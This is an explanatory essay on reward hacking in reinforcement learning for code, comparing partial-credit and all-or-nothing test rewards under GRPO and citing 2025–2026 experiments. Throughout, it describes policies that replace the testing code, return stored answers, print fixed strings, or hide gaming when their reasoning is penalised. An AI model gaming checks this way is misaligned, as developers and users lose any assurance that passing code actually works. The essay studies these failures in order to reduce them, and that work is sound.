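A policy can game the tests even when its reward comes only from running the program, with no learned score for its lines or its reasoning. It does this by passing the tests without solving the task. A simple example is the program that always returns 8 for Maya's purchase. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, lists other kinds, such as reading the expected answers from the test file or editing the test files.

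Credit for each test passed, the obvious dense reward when programs are scored by tests, cannot separate a complete hack from a correct solution. A program that appears to pass every test gets full marks whether the reward gives credit for each test or only for passing all of them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a common belief that denser rewards leave less room for hacking, but per-test credit can only change the scores of the other programs in the group.

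### What partial credit does to the group

Take the request for a program that computes change, checked by ten tests. Suppose GRPO samples four programs, one of which replaces the testing code with its own:

| Program | Tests passed | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, credit per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the testing code | 10 (apparently) | +1.73 | +1.02 |
| Fails only on exact payment | 9 | −0.58 | +0.76 |
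| Handles half the cases | 5 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| Handles none | 0 | −0.58 | −1.52 |

The all-or-nothing reward reinforces only the hack. Credit per test also reinforces the nearly correct program, and the hack's advantage is about 40% smaller.

In general, if a share p of the group gets full marks and the other programs' scores have mean m and variance v, the advantage of full marks is

√[(1 − p) / (p + v/(1 − m)²)]

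Under the all-or-nothing reward, v is zero, so the hack's advantage is as large as it can be. Raising the group average is not enough to reduce it. If the three honest programs each passed exactly half the tests, the average would rise, but the hack's advantage would still be 1.73 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, the advantage shrinks only when the honest programs' scores differ from one another. In methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, a higher average does reduce the hack's advantage, from 0.75 to 0.40 in the earlier example.

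### Paying for the easy cases

Partial credit also rewards hacks that would score 0 under an all-or-nothing reward. Suppose three genuine attempts at a hard problem pass no tests, and a fourth program returns stored answers to the two examples in the problem statement. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all four score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With credit per test, the fourth scores 0.2 and gets an advantage of +1.73, the same advantage a complete solution would get in its place.

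Giving less credit for early, easy tests does not solve this. *RefineRL* (2026) does so by squaring the share of tests passed before the first failure. If the two examples come first, the program with stored answers would score 0.04 instead of 0.2, but GRPO would still give it an advantage of +1.73.

The developers of DeepCoder, an open model with 14 billion parameters, chose an all-or-nothing reward. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this prevents tricks such as printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only simple cases. It does so when the program passes only some of the tests used for the reward, but a program that games all of them still gets the full reward.

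Honest programs can also earn partial credit without getting closer to a solution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trace this to the number of easy tests. With n tests, the gap between program i's score and the group average is

(1/n) Σ (p_ij − ρ_j)

where the sum runs over the tests j, p_ij is 1 if the program passes test j and 0 if it fails, and ρ_j is the share of the group that passes it. A test that every program passes cancels out. Passing a test that only a tenth of the group passes adds 0.9/n, and passing one that half the group passes adds 0.5/n. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one, but a large number of easier tests can outweigh it. Before training, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B on 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming problems. A test counted as easy if over 80% of the model's programs passed it.

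Suppose eight of ten tests use small inputs and two need an efficient algorithm. A slow brute-force program passes the eight small tests and scores 0.8. A program with the right algorithm but one bug passes both large tests and five small ones, and scores 0.7. In a group of just these two, the slow program gets an advantage of +1 and the more promising one gets −1. Counting each large test four times would reverse the order, giving the slow program 0.50 and the other 0.81. VeRPO, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, sets such weights automatically. It gives less credit for tests that most programs pass and for tests that are similar in difficulty to many others, and it adds a separate reward for passing every test.

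Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, measured how often an unpromising program passes more tests than one that is easier to fix. They took 392 problems on which every sampled program had failed at least one test, and had DeepSeek-R1 compare the failures with a working solution. On 318 problems, some failures looked fixable with small changes, while others were unpromising because they used a different algorithm, ran too slowly or fitted only the tests. On 116 of the 318 (36.5%), the best unpromising program passed more tests than the best fixable one. The unpromising group includes legitimate but slow programs, so this figure is not a rate of hacking.

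### Does hacking spread more slowly?

Two 2026 experiments compared the rules and measured hacking directly. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, in an environment with a flaw that let a program replace the function that tested it. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, for 400 updates per run, and each update used 16 programs for each of 16 problems. One reward gave 3 points for passing every test and nothing otherwise, while the other gave 3 times the share of tests passed. Both added 0.5 points for code that compiled.

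Hacking took over slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The hack took longer to spread, though the policy took no longer to find its first one. The first 50 hacks had a lower average advantage under partial credit, as the group calculation predicts. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the higher average reward. Since they normalised advantages, the variation in the other programs' scores must also have mattered.

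By the end of training, hacking had reached about the same level under both rewards, and partial credit had only a slight edge in performance. This makes sense for a hack that earns full marks, because partial credit can narrow the gap between its score and those of honest attempts but can't make them score higher than the hack. With ten seeds, the experiment could have missed a real but modest delay. It also provides little evidence about hacks that pass only some of the tests, which partial credit could encourage.

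Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a similar delay in a writing task. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to write short texts that met nine rules, such as using no commas. The reward combined a score for the rules with a hidden bonus for including the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The table shows how many updates it took before half the texts contained the word:

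| Score for the rules | Updates until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| All nine required | 38 |
| Any one sufficient | 51 |
| Average over nine | 58 |
| Average over seven | 77 |

When the model had to satisfy all nine rules, it almost never succeeded, so nearly all the variation in reward came from the hidden word. Averaging the rule scores gave training something else to improve. But dropping two rules delayed the hack about as much as switching from all-or-nothing scoring to averaging, so the task's difficulty mattered as well as how fine-grained the score was. Hacking also came fairly early when satisfying any one rule was enough, because the model already got full marks for the rules and could gain only the bonus.

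The writing experiment is weaker evidence about code because it rewarded the hack with a separate bonus, whereas a program that games tests earns the same reward as a correct one. Prime Intellect also reports only one figure for each condition. Still, both experiments suggest that partial credit can slow a hack without preventing it.

Wong and colleagues credit Baker and colleagues (2025) with finding that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning can also hide gaming instead of ending it.

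### Does partial credit produce better programs?

Most comparisons of the two rewards measure only how many problems the trained model solves. Li and colleagues ran the most careful one, with 768 updates and otherwise identical settings. The table gives the average share of problems solved on two sets of contest-style problems, with one attempt and with 16:

| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, credit per test | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, credit per test |
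|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of these runs, but the advantage disappeared. With 16 attempts, partial credit did worse than the all-or-nothing reward in all four comparisons. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, an idea from *MiMo* (2025), and using partial credit for only the first third of training. Neither clearly beat the all-or-nothing reward.

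To find out why, they applied a single small update to an early version of the model, using groups in which no program had passed every test, and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. With partial credit, its probability barely changed because some programs in a group raised it and others lowered it, so the effects largely cancelled. The all-or-nothing reward would have produced no update on these groups, so partial credit gave the model more feedback but little useful direction.

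Other results are mixed. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports 61.0% on LiveCodeBench with credit per test and 59.2% without it. Wang and colleagues let the model revise its program after seeing test results. In their experiments, plain partial credit lowered accuracy on Codeforces contest problems from 31.6% to 29.4%, while VeRPO's weighted credit raised it to 40.4%. The weighting therefore seems to matter more than the number of possible scores, but none of these results show whether the models gamed the tests less.

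### Credit for running and printing

Some rewards give credit before a program passes any test. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, wanted to separate programs that almost work from those that do not run at all. In their benchmark of existing models, about a quarter of the failures printed nothing, sometimes because the program computed a value and never printed it. Their staged score is:

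| What the program does | Score |
|---|---|
| Does not parse as Python | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 · k/T |

A program that prints a fixed word scores 0.6 without passing any tests, so solving the problem adds only 0.4. The full reward weights this score at 0.6 and a security score at 0.4. The program is harmless, so it gets a perfect security score and a total of 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76 out of 1.

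A policy could score higher by printing a fixed word than by trying to solve the problem. Suppose half of its real attempts fail to parse and score 0, while the other half run, pass a quarter of the tests and score 0.7. Those attempts average (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35 on the staged score, compared with 0.6 for printing a fixed word.

The published results neither show nor rule out that training exploited this. Sijwali and Saha tested each model on 20 problems. The best version trained with PPO wrote valid Python for 60% of them, compared with 45% for the starting model, and passed at least one test on only one problem. If the model had learned to write only trivial programs, nearly all its outputs should have been valid. But the paper does not report how many programs printed something and passed no tests, and it includes no run with an all-or-nothing reward.

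The reported average rewards do not help either. They are between 0.40 and 0.41, and the perfect security scores alone account for 0.40. The valid programs should have added more than 0.01 under the staged score, so the averages appear to use a different formula, perhaps the share of tests passed.

A similar reward did lead to hacking in *Agnostics* (2025), which trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua programs. In two runs, a program earned 0.2 if it finished without an error but gave a wrong output, and 1 if it passed every test. The partial reward rose faster than the full reward. The policy often presented its answer as a draft and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string.

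The two runs solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out Codeforces problems, while the model trained without partial credit solved 24.8%. On a second benchmark, the two runs solved 18.6% and 20.2%, and that model solved 23.0%. The difference on the second benchmark could be noise, since two other runs without partial credit, at the same group size and temperature, solved 19.9% and 21.6%.

Credit for intermediate stages is harder to game when the policy cannot produce the evidence that earns it. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives a reward of 0.1 for each milestone that a program reports reaching, such as loading the data or training a model. A separate copy of the language model inserts the lines that print these reports. If the policy wrote those lines, it could earn the credit by printing the messages without doing the work.
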